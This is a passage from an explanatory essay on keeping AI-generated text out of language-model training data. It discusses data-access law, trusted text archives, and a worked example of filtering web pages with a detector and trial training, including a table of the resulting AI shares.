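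Existing competition law would seldom help. Under European Union rules, a newcomer would usually have to show that a company dominates its market and is abusing that position by refusing access without good justification. The company could cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy to justify its refusal. Germany added a rule on access to data in 2021, but Burden and colleagues say it has not yet proved effective, perhaps because start-ups rarely plan their business around long lawsuits against large companies.

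One proposal is for a trusted body, such as an international organisation, to hold the text and charge for each use. The fee would depend on the commercial importance of the training, and research use might be free. Part of the income would go to the main contributors. Where text is too sensitive to hand over, a newcomer might use federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays with its holder. Many people would still object to strangers training models on their old emails, and the proposal would need to address that objection.

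Producers of filler could not add to a fixed collection from before 2022, so it would be hard for them to exploit. But it would become outdated, like any old crawl. To stay useful, an archive would have to keep collecting text from known writers and record when each piece arrived. It could publish a fingerprint of each file on the day it was stored, so that later users could check that nobody had changed the text.

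How urgent this is depends on how much harm AI text does. Burden and colleagues warn that models could produce "increasingly useless" output, but the experiments with accumulated data do not support this. They acknowledge that the size of the effect is uncertain, and argue for acting early because contamination is hard to reverse. The loss of rare knowledge is a better reason to keep such archives than the threat of total collapse.

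### Combining the signs

Suppose a curator has 3,000 pages from before late 2022 and 1,000 from the latest crawl, of which people wrote 760 and AI wrote or edited 240. The curator could proceed as follows:

1. Keep the old pages exactly as the crawler saved them, subject to the usual filters.
2. Group the new pages by site and run an accurate detector on a few pages from each. Check more pages from sites that have few links or did not exist before 2022, and drop sites where most of the sample is AI-written.
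3. Sort the remaining pages into batches by subject and type of site. Train small models with and without each batch, at a low learning rate, and test them on rare subjects as well as common ones.
4. Pay for text on subjects where few new human pages are left, and audit a sample from each seller.

The outcome depends on how the AI pages are spread across sites. Suppose 200 of them are on sites that are mostly AI-written, along with 10 human pages, and the detector finds sites that hold 180 of the 200 and all 10 of the human ones. The trials then remove another 50 human pages and 20 AI pages, and the curator buys 200 pages, of which 4 turn out to be AI-written:

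| | Human pages | AI pages | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pages | 760 | 240 | 24% |
| After checking sites | 750 | 60 | 7.4% |
| After trial training | 700 | 40 | 5.4% |
| With licensed pages | 896 | 44 | 4.7% |
| With old pages | 3,896 | 44 | 1.1% |

The curator keeps 700 of the 760 new human pages. Someone who took only pages from the best-linked domains would keep about 24.

The procedure depends heavily on the detector. If text from a new model evades it, all 240 AI pages pass the second step, and trial training may not reveal them if they are fluent and mostly correct. The failure would then be easy to miss because the old pages would lower the AI share of the whole collection to 6%. AI text would still make up 24% of the new pages, which are the only ones that cover recent events.

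Small sites could lose out even if the detector works. Suppose the roofing contractor started the firm in 2024, has four pages and no links, and used a chatbot to tidy the grammar. The detector may flag the page, which has no old copy or well-known name as evidence of its quality. Including its advice on an unusual kind of roof tile would not change the average score in a trial. A curator could protect some of these pages by keeping a random sample of small sites and having roofers read a few of them, but this costs far more per page than any classifier.

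Producers of filler will also adapt. If curators favour sites that existed before 2022, old addresses will become more valuable and more people will buy them. A curator can compare a site's new pages with its old ones and treat a sudden change of subject as a warning, but this check would miss a buyer who keeps to the old subject. The procedure is also limited to pages that exist and that the curator can obtain. The curator can offer to pay for a licence when a newspaper has closed its site to scrapers, but a newspaper that has dismissed its reporters has no new reporting to license.
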